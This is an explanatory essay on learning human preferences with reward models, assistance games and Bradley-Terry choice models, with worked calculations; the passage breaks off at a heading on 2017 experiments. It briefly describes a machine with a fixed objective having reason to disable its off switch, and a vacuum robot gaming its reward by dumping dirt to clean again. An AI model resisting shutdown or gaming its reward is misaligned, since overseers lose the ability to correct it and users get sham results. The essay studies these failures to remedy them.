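# Learning human preferences with deep networks under uncertainty: reward models and Stuart Russell's program

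## Russell's proposal and what a working system would need

Reward modelling is a way of teaching a machine what people want. People judge examples of the machine's work, a neural network learns to predict those judgments as a score, and further training adjusts the machine until its work scores well. Companies train most general-purpose AI assistants with some version of this method. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a broader approach, in which machines pursue human preferences but start out unsure what they are and learn about them from human behaviour. Reward models seem like an obvious way to do this, because nobody can write down everything people care about and neural networks are good at learning distinctions that nobody can write down. How well they suit the purpose depends first on what Russell's proposal requires.

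### The standard model

Russell objects to how the field defined its goal. Under what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its objectives, and people supply the objectives. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives examples from across the field. Some planning software takes a cost function and a goal and returns the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system takes a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Russell grants that this approach has worked very well. In Go, for example, winning the game is the complete objective. He claims the approach breaks down outside such settings, because people are very unlikely to state what they want completely and correctly.

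A slightly wrong objective can do a lot of damage. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again repeatedly. The reward function was nearly right, and a less capable robot might never have revealed the difference between what it rewarded and what the designer wanted.

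Suppose a person cares about five things and the written objective mentions four. All five draw on the same budget of time, money or energy, so the machine can raise its score by taking resources from the fifth and using them on the other four. Nothing in the objective marks a point at which to stop. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective leads to arbitrarily large losses for the person, and traces the result to this combination of incompleteness and shared resources. His everyday example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up promoting polarising or addictive content. He argues that better AI makes this failure worse, because people give capable systems more consequential work and those systems exploit the gap more thoroughly. People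 may also be unable to correct the machine, because it cannot achieve its objective once switched off and so has a reason to disable the switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason.

### Three principles

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out an alternative in three principles, which also appear in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The first is that "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences," so the machine has no interests of its own to weigh against them. The second departs from the standard model: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." The third is about how to reduce that uncertainty: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior." Russell means behaviour in a wide sense. In *If We Succeed* he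 includes commands, requests, permissions, inaction, the objects people make and the social structures they live in.

Russell points out that uncertainty about the objective, his second principle, changes nothing if no further evidence can arrive. A machine that maximises expected reward can then pursue the average of the objectives it considers possible, and it will behave just like a machine with a fixed objective. The two models therefore differ in what Russell calls the flow of preference information from people to machines at "run-time", while the system is working. A system that learns about preferences only during training has most of the problems of the standard model.

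The proposal also does not require a machine that ends up knowing exactly what people want. Russell discussed this with The Information in October 2026 (*Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*), after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he now regrets his early use of the term "alignment" because people take it to mean a perfect match between machine and human goals, which he considers unattainable.

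### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, with Russell among them, turned the principles into mathematics in 2016. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; most researchers now say "assistance game". It has two players, a human H and a robot R (any machine will do), and these ingredients:

- a set of states of the world, S, and a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R;
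- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where a single value θ encodes one complete account of what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), the same for both players;
- a starting distribution P₀(s₀, θ), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The initial state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward, and both try to maximize the discounted sum of rewards. Because they share the reward, the robot gains from learning θ and the human gains from teaching it, though the rules don't require either to do so.

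The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning also infers a reward function from behaviour, but it assumes the person is acting alone and unobserved. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell said that a robot that watched someone's morning routine, inferred the reward and naively optimised it would wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. In an assistance game, the reward is for the human having coffee, so the robot should have a cup ready.

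The robot's knowledge takes the form of a belief b, a probability for every θ in Θ. It begins as the prior and changes by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ) / Σ b(θ̃) · π_H(a_H | s, θ̃), where the sum runs over every θ̃ in Θ.

Here π_H(a_H | s, θ) is the human model, the probability that a person who wants θ takes action a_H in state s. The new belief is the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies (rules for choosing actions) depends only on the current state and this belief, so the robot can discard the rest of the history. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what an action means depends on the human's whole policy, so the robot has to consider what the person would have done under every other goal. The basic game also assumes that θ is fixed, but real preferences change. *Provably Optimal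 Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows θ to change from round to round.

### One observed action

A simplified version of an example from the 2016 paper shows how the update works. A human and a robot make office supplies. The reward is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple. Suppose θ is either 0.2, if the human mainly wants staples, or 0.8, if the human mainly wants paperclips. The robot gives each value a probability of one half. The human moves first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

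With no evidence, the average θ is 0.5. Ninety of either item is worth 45 and the even split is worth 50, so the robot should hedge. Now the human makes two staples. Assume a human model in which people choose the action that suits their goal best with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The probability of what the robot saw is 0.8 under the staples goal and 0.1 under the paperclips goal, and the posterior for the staples goal is

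(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89.

The average θ falls to about 0.27. Ninety staples now have an expected value of 66, compared with 50 for the even split, so the robot should make staples.

With the same observation and prior, a different model of human behavior can change what the robot should do. If people are so careless that they take their best action with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.3, the same two staples move the posterior only to 0.57. Ninety staples are then worth just under 49, and the robot should still make 50 of each.

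The full example, in which θ can take any value from 0 to 1, shows why a sensible human would teach. Suppose a person has θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1.00, so acting alone, she would make two staples. But a robot that expects people to act that way would conclude that θ is between 0 and 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, the robot would have split its production, which would have been worth 50 to her. So she should give up 0.02 on her own production to gain 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that making one of each is better for anyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92. People who know that a machine is learning from them have good reason to act differently from people who don't, and a machine whose model of humans ignores this will misinterpret them.

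### A written objective as evidence

Bayes' rule can be applied to any human behaviour for which there is a model of how people produce it, including writing a reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the reward the designer intended. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a reward function the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, judged by their true preferences. In symbols, the probability of writing w̃ when the true reward function is w* is proportional to exp(β × the true reward earned in training by the behaviour w̃ produces), where β measures how reliably designers choose good reward functions.

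The test case for inverse reward design is a robot that must cross a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. The designer never thought of lava, and the training map has none, so a robot that takes the written reward literally may drive through any lava it meets. Under inverse reward design, the robot remains uncertain about lava because a reward function that heavily penalised it would have produced the same behaviour in training. The researchers had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of reward functions from its posterior, and it went around the lava. It also avoided lava in a harder version with no lava detector, where terrain appeared only as 50 raw numbers per cell. All the methods did much worse, however, when the reward relied on a classifier that had already sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The researchers acknowledge that the robot avoids unfamiliar things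 indiscriminately, so it would also avoid a pot of gold it had never seen before.

### The parts list

These toy problems come with everything filled in. Anyone who wants to build a working assistant on Russell's principles has to supply the following:

- A space of reward functions, with a prior over it, wide enough to contain something close to what people actually want.
- A human model that says how choices, ratings or commands depend on preferences, and that remains roughly right when people are careless, mistaken or trying to teach.
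- Some way to hold uncertainty over that space and update it as evidence comes in, at a cost a computer can bear.
- A way to choose questions, since human attention is expensive and most questions teach little.
- A rule for acting in the meantime. Maximising the average is one such rule and planning for the worst case is another; a machine might also wait, or ask.

The first item has held the field back most visibly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an assistant for building houses in Minecraft, reports that earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, took place on small two-dimensional grids, and had goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

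Computation is part of the reason. The exact 2016 method treats both players as controlled by an imaginary coordinator who cannot see θ and so must choose, at every step, an action for the human under each possible θ. With five actions, there are 5¹⁰ combinations (nearly ten million) for ten possible goals and about 95 trillion for twenty. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows θ. Their method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational. It makes the game much easier to solve, but someone still has to specify the possible goals.

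The list of candidate goals is the more serious problem. Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, so a goal that starts at zero stays at zero whatever people do. If what the person wants is missing from the list, more evidence only makes the robot more confident in the least bad of the wrong goals. Hadfield-Menell shows in his thesis that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about can go on taking suboptimal actions indefinitely. Replacing the list with adjustable weights on hand-picked features is of limited help, because the choice of features still restricts which goals the robot can consider. The lava robot's reward was linear in its features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if they had encoded terrain as plain colour values, probably no reward function in their space would have represented the true one well.

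Russell proposes never assigning any hypothesis zero probability, according to Rohin Shah's newsletter summary of *Human Compatible*. A system would start with simple reward functions and expand the set whenever they explain people's behaviour badly. Shah thinks this could work in principle but doubts that the computation would be feasible.

### Learning the reward instead

A neural network offers a different way to get a large space of reward functions. It is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring its error and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The network forms its own features from the data, so nobody has to choose them. If it outputs a single score, each setting of the weights gives a different reward function.

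The other half is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards for the results and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. The policy is usually also a neural network.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, combines the two. For a chatbot, it starts with a network that engineers have trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text, and then on examples of good answers. People compare pairs of the chatbot's answers and pick the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people picked. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well.

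That last stage normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, because the reward model was trained only on answers like the ones people compared, and its scores for very different answers mean little. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy π and a starting policy π₀, it is the sum, over all possible answers y, of π(y) · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which is zero when the two policies are identical. If the starting policy chose evenly between two answers and the new one chooses the first nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. Training then maximises the policy's average score minus β times the divergence, where β here sets the strength of the penalty.

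Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind made the fullest early case for this route in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). They propose using a reward model to learn what to achieve and reinforcement learning to learn how to achieve it. The proposal assumes, first, that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They reason that most people manage to learn what others want, and that neural networks have already learned other fuzzy concepts, such as what distinguishes a picture of a cat from one of a dog, given enough labelled examples. The second assumption is that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose answers are quick to check but can take exponentially long to find, such as planning a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. They concede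 that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation.

If the assumptions hold, the approach has several practical advantages. People need to judge only a sample of what the machine does, because the reward model predicts their judgments of the rest. They can judge results without working out which earlier actions caused them. Engineers can test the reward model separately from the policy, and can swap in a better learning algorithm without teaching the preferences again. For work that nobody can judge unaided, Leike and colleagues suggest recursive reward modelling, in which people get help from other machines, each trained by reward modelling on a simpler job. For example, a person judging a machine-written fantasy novel could rely on other machines to summarise the plot or check the spelling.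 Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors would accumulate from one level to the next.

Leike and colleagues also argue that a suitable reward function exists if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, namely one that rewards the machine if and only if its history so far is acceptable. This is true, but it leaves open whether a network of realistic size could learn that function from a practical number of judgments. They acknowledge this, and call loopholes in the learned reward possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. They also set aside the question of whose preferences to learn, assuming one machine and one user.

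They are both sympathetic to the assistance game and sceptical of it. They observe that it replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior over reward functions, which may be no easier. It also assumes that people know their own θ, but a person who did might simply transmit it, which would end the game. In practice, people know their preferences only in part and find it easier to say which of two results they prefer, and reward models learn from such comparisons. This is a fair criticism of the 2016 model as an engineering plan.

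The case for reward models is strongest on the first item of the parts list, where hand-written goals do worst, and weaker on uncertainty. Leike and colleagues wanted reward models to report their uncertainty, so that the machine could ask for feedback where it would help most and defer to a person in unfamiliar situations. They judged that the deep learning of 2018 could not yet provide good enough estimates for this. Hadfield-Menell made a similar judgment about the Bayesian methods of 2021 in his interview with Filan. As late as 2022, Russell was predicting that the field would return from end-to-end deep learning towards logic and probability.

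Standard RLHF does not use such estimates. The reward model returns one number for each answer, and the policy maximises that number as if it were correct. Laidlaw and colleagues add that training an assistant to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages it from asking what the user meant. The objective comes from people's judgments instead of a programmer's formula, but once the reward model is finished, the policy again pursues a fixed objective, which is the arrangement Russell set out to replace.

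## How people's choices become evidence about what they want

Russell's assistance game and RLHF both need a model of how people choose in order to treat their choices as evidence about what they want. Most reward models use one that psychologists and statisticians had developed by the 1950s for different purposes.

### From handwriting to rewards

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. He supposed that each specimen of handwriting sets off some process in the observer, though his law did not depend on what kind of process it was. The strength of the process varies around an average for that specimen, and the observer prefers whichever specimen registers higher on that occasion. The better specimen nearly always wins if the two are far apart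 in quality, but the observer often picks the worse one if they are close. A researcher can therefore infer how far apart two specimens are from the proportion of people who prefer one to the other, and can build a whole scale from such comparisons.

Thurstone assumed that the variation follows a bell curve. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula that is easier to compute and gives similar answers. In terms of rewards, it is

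P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and another a reward of 2. The gap is 1, so people should prefer the first answer 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives more than 99%. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the gap at 1 and the probability at 73%, so we can't use comparisons to find where zero lies on the scale. The formula also implies that if 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% should prefer A to C.

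That prediction fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no assignment of one score to each item can produce such a cycle. For this reason, *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops the assumption that each item has one hidden score, though most reward models keep it.

The psychologist Duncan Luce extended the idea in 1959 to any number of options, each with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The number β measures how reliably people choose well. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. Researchers call this the noisy-rational or Boltzmann-rational model. Unlike the human model in the earlier paperclip example, which treated every mistake as equally likely, this one makes mistakes rarer the more reward they lose. The model handles near-duplicate options badly. Someone who likes cars and buses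 equally should take each half the time. But if half the buses are red and half are blue, and the model counts them as separate options, it predicts that the person will drive only a third of the time.

Both Thurstone's formula and Bradley and Terry's give each item its own score, so neither can predict judgments about an item that nobody has compared. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) instead treats the score as an unknown function of an item's features. Its prior, a Gaussian process, makes items with similar features likely to have similar scores, so each comparison also improves the score estimates for similar items. For a new pair, the probability that people prefer the first item is Φ(gap/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the estimated difference in score, and σ² is the sum of two variances. One variance comes from noise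 in human judgments (aleatoric uncertainty), and the other from what is still unknown about the gap (epistemic uncertainty).

Suppose the estimated gap is 1 and judgment noise has a variance of 1. With no uncertainty about the gap, the prediction is Φ(1), or 84%. If uncertainty about the gap adds a variance of 3, the prediction drops to Φ(0.5), or 69%. Accounting for this uncertainty is much closer to Russell's second principle than using a single score. But someone has to supply the features and a measure of similarity, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct items, so ten times as many items take about a thousand times as long. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the approach to people who cannot tell similar items apart and to choices involving several conflicting goals.

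Researchers in reinforcement learning approached the problem through demonstrations. In their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good, so an algorithm needs another rule for choosing among the candidates.

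Preference-based reinforcement learning returned to comparisons, with a person watching two trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and picking the better one. Some methods adjust the policy directly until it agrees with the person's choices, while others first estimate a reward function. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used a deep neural network as the reward function, and RLHF for chatbots developed from that work.

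### One scheme for many kinds of behaviour

People also reveal what they want by correcting a machine, giving it instructions or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that noisy-rational choice can cover nearly all of these behaviours. For each kind, their method needs the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. The rule is necessary because a reward function scores what the robot does, so it can't directly score a person's shove or instruction.

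| What the person does | What the person could have done | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two trajectories | Picked the other one | The two trajectories |
| Demonstrates a task | Shown any other trajectory | All possible trajectories |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it any other way | The planned path, bent smoothly to fit each push |
| Switches the robot off | Left it running | Stopping where it is, or carrying on |
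| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | The behaviour that each reward function produces |

Suppose a robot with an off switch considers it equally likely that carrying on is worth 2 more than stopping or 2 less. With β equal to 1, a person would switch the robot off 12% of the time in the first case and 88% of the time in the second. If the person presses the switch, the robot should become 88% confident that carrying on was worse than stopping. It can use that conclusion in later tasks.

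Different kinds of behaviour carry different amounts of information. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to reach a goal without crossing or dirtying a rug. If a person compares two paths to the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out rewards that favour crossing the rug but learns nothing about the goal. A demonstration rules out more, because the person could have gone anywhere and still went to the goal. But nobody observes the set of alternatives behind a demonstration, so the designer has to guess it, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

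Jeon and colleagues also defend the noisy-rational formula. Suppose a modeler knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best option. Of all the distributions that fit this fact, the noisy-rational one has the highest entropy, meaning it adds the least further information. This makes it a reasonable default for a modeler who knows nothing else about how people go wrong, though psychologists know a good deal about that.

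Jeon and colleagues note that a full Bayesian update over reward functions often takes too much computation, so many methods keep only the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Neural-network reward models usually do the same, using a training loss based on Bradley and Terry's formula. They take their model of how people choose from this line of work but usually don't compute a posterior over reward functions.

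### Rewards that fit the same choices

Several reward functions may fit even unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, worked out exactly which ones fit for many kinds of data and asked when the ambiguity matters. The ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits would lead the machine to the same decisions.

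Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. For example, a robot might gain 5 points whenever it enters the kitchen and lose 5 whenever it leaves. With a small adjustment for discounting, such bonuses never change which policy is best, so a demonstrator's behaviour cannot reveal them, and a robot that only needs a good policy does not need to know them.

Other ambiguities cause trouble only when circumstances change. Suppose a plumbing repair is equally likely to leave a room dry or flooded. A reward of 0 for both results has the same average as a reward of 100 for dry and −100 for flooded, so a demonstrator who must act before seeing the result would behave the same way under either. If the robot then moves to a building where the same repair causes a flood only one time in ten, the average rises to 80 under the second reward function but stays at 0 under the first. Skalse and colleagues prove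 that demonstrations can leave the reward essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in the new environment. The proof requires a reward that can depend on how an action turns out, as many human preferences do.

Comparisons have an advantage here, because a person can compare the dry room with the flooded one directly. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited noisy comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour, including very short and empty ones, determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. This works only because people make mistakes, since the choices of someone who never errs reveal the order of the options but not the size of the gaps between them.

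Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give an example in which the size of a preference matters. A safe action is worth 0. A risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning some amount, so it is worth taking only if the win is more than 10. A person who compares results without error prefers the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so these comparisons can't show whether the risk is worth taking. In principle, the rate of mistakes would distinguish the two cases. With β equal to 1, Bradley and Terry's formula implies that the person would choose the safe outcome over a win of 9 about once in 8,000 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. Few projects could collect enough comparisons to measure that difference. Asking people to choose between gambles instead of results would supply the missing information even if they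 made no mistakes, but they would have to weigh probabilities correctly.

Inferring the gaps between items from how often people misjudge them also requires the noise to have the assumed form. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three specimens, A, B and C, where judgments of B vary more than judgments of A, and judgments of C vary more still. 71% of judgments favour B over A and 71% favour C over B, yet the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Bradley and Terry's formula would estimate the two gaps as equal, and more data would increase confidence in that wrong estimate.

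The arbitrary zero point can also cause trouble. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a destination. Adding 2 points to every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the robot now gains 1 point per step, so it scores highest by never arriving. Adding a constant is harmless for a chatbot that receives one score for a complete reply, but it may not be for a system that decides when to stop working.

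Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence with different blind spots always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But they add that most sources seem to have similar blind spots in any one environment, so it may be more useful to watch people in several environments.

### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume a model of the human. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could infer without one. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and limitations. The machine observes only the behaviour and has to work out both parts.

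Suppose a man misses the early train every morning. He may want to catch it and be bad at getting up, or he may prefer the later train and be good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable model of how the person plans. At the extreme, a person who perfectly pursues a goal behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because the same alternative explanations are available in each. If a machine treats all these reward functions as possible, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them is half the worst possible loss.

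When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, the explanation with the opposite goal is about as simple as the sensible one, since a program can convert one into the other by reversing two signs. Some useless explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In their view, the sensible explanation has to be long because it must specify human biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. The claim about opposite goals is much firmer, because it requires only a programming language in which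 reversing a sign takes little code.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that do not come from observation alone, and that machines need some of them too. These assumptions vary somewhat between people. When the psychologists Slovic and Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about risky choices, they disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

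Bradley and Terry's formula makes a normative assumption of this kind: people choose the better option more often than the worse one. That is enough to rule out the opposite goal, and it seems a safe assumption for many simple comparisons. However, the formula does not account for consistent mistakes. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but if raters reliably mistake confidence for accuracy, the reward model will learn to reward confidence, and more ratings will reinforce this.

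### When the human model is wrong

Knox and colleagues tested a more specific assumption. When people compare clips of behaviour, most methods assume that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best that was possible. When actions have predictable effects, regret is

(best total achievable from the start) − (reward during the clip + best total achievable from the end).

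Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step. One clip shows it driving two steps towards its destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both clips add up to −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the van has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Putting the difference into the same logistic formula gives a 98% probability of preferring the first clip.

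To compare the models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online the rules and payoffs of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, then collected 1,812 preferences from the 50 who understood it. On held-out preferences, the regret model had an average prediction loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the person's actual answer, compared with 54% for summed reward. The improvement is modest, and the experiment used payoffs that the researchers had taught people rather than preferences they already had.

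With large samples, both the regret and summed-reward models produced nearly optimal driving, but with small ones the regret model succeeded more often. This test gave summed reward an advantage, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons to improve its performance. Without that batch, summed reward led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always identifies the best policies, whereas preferences based on summed reward may not. The proof assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is least likely in the tasks where they most need a machine's help. The regret model is harder to use, since computing regret requires finding the best achievable result under every reward function the learner considers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for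 RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains appealing because it is simpler.

According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), if people judge by regret but a network is trained as if they judged by summed reward, it estimates each action's advantage rather than its reward. An action's advantage is how much worse it is than the best available action. The summed-reward and regret models predict the same choices when two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Comparing two complete replies to the same question is a common use that meets these conditions, so the choice of model should matter less for simple chatbots than for systems whose work people judge partway through.

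Inferring preferences from choices is harder when people do not yet know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person choosing repeatedly among several options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. In each round the person suggests an arm, the robot decides which one to try, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees only the suggestions. If the robot assumes that the person already knows the best arm and sometimes makes mistakes, it should choose whatever the person suggests most often. But a person who is still learning may settle on the first arm that seems good enough. The robot then keeps choosing that arm, and the person never discovers a better one.

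Chan and colleagues simulated this with four arms, 50 rounds and five learning strategies. For four of the five strategies, robots that treated learners as informed but careless did worse than no robot. In a separate test, the researchers inferred the rewards from a learner's first five choices. For three of the strategies, treating the learner as already informed gave a worse estimate than ignoring the choices and keeping the prior.

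The results were much better when the robot had the right model. One strategy repeats an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. It performs poorly alone, but the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last attempt succeeded. When the robot used the right model of this strategy, the pair did almost as well as the best unassisted strategy. Hadfield-Menell points out in his thesis that such signalling can fail arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes it with the wrong model. But the robot's model did not always have to be exact. A robot trained to help a simple learner, who usually picks the arm with the best record so far and occasionally tries another at random, also helped every other simulated person except the one with a near-optimal strategy. All the simulated people followed simple learning rules, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that real people may learn differently.

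When a model of human choice does not fit, one remedy is to change the people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* takes this approach, with the aim of getting people's choices to follow the model the algorithm assumes. This could work for paid raters, whom a company can train. It is less suited to Russell's proposal, in which a machine also has to learn from the ordinary behaviour of people without such training.

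The other approach is to learn the human model along with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work that used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. They also see promise in starting from the noisy-rational model and letting a flexible planner adapt to the person's behaviour. Both methods still need normative assumptions, though weaker ones than noisy rationality alone. A list of possible biases, like a list of possible goals, may also omit the right one. If the person's actual bias is missing, the machine will attribute the behaviour to something else, perhaps a preference the person does not have.

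## How a neural network represents and learns a reward

Bradley and Terry's formula turns a pair of rewards into a probability of preference. In a chatbot's reward model, a neural network computes each reward, a single number, from a prompt and an answer. Engineers usually build this network from an existing language model, so it starts with a great deal of information about text and a tendency to score some values above others. Training on comparisons may or may not correct that tendency.

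### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The network's layers adjust each vector according to the tokens around it. In ordinary use, a final layer converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Predicting the next token well requires a lot of information about what came before, so this vector reflects the text's subject, its tone and often whether it makes sense.

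To make a reward model, engineers replace that final layer with a much smaller one. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward-model designs from ETH Zurich, sets out the usual arrangement. The pretrained model turns the prompt x and the answer y into a vector z, and a small output layer, or head, turns z into a reward. The simplest head multiplies each number in z by a weight and adds the results:

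r(x, y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

In large models d is several thousand. Training may adjust only the head, or it may adjust the language model's own weights as well.

The training data consist of n prompts, each with an answer y⁺ that someone preferred and an answer y⁻ that they rejected. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

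The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that Bradley and Terry's formula gives to the choice the person made. If that probability is 90%, the pair adds 0.11 to the total. A probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one of 10% adds 2.3, so confident mistakes add the most.

Suppose that z has only two numbers, and that the first happens to measure how directly an answer addresses the question and the second how long it is. (The numbers in real vectors rarely have such tidy meanings.) The preferred answer has z⁺ = (2, 1), the rejected one has z⁻ = (1, 3), and both weights start at 0.5. The rewards are then 1.5 and 2.0. The network ranks the answers in the wrong order, gives the person's choice a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, and has a loss of 0.97. Calculus gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and training takes a small step that way:

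change in w = η · (1 − p) · (z⁺ − z⁻)

Here p is the probability the network gave to the person's choice, and η sets the step size. With η at 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.62 × (1, −2), or about (0.06, −0.12). The weight on directness rises to 0.56 and the weight on length falls to 0.38. The preferred answer still scores 1.5, but the rejected one drops to 1.69, and the probability of the person's choice rises to 45%. Repeating the step would put the answers in the right order. If the network had already given the person's choice a probability of 99%, the step would have been about sixty times smaller.

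This update lowered the weight on length even though the person may not have cared about length. Training on a pair changes the weight on every feature that differs between the two answers, and only other pairs, in which people prefer the longer answer, can undo a mistaken change. The update also changed the scores of answers that nobody compared. For example, the score of an answer to an unrelated question with the vector (1, 4) fell by 0.44. The pretrained network therefore provides the features and the measure of similarity that a researcher had to supply in Chu and Ghahramani's method.

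### The 2017 experiments

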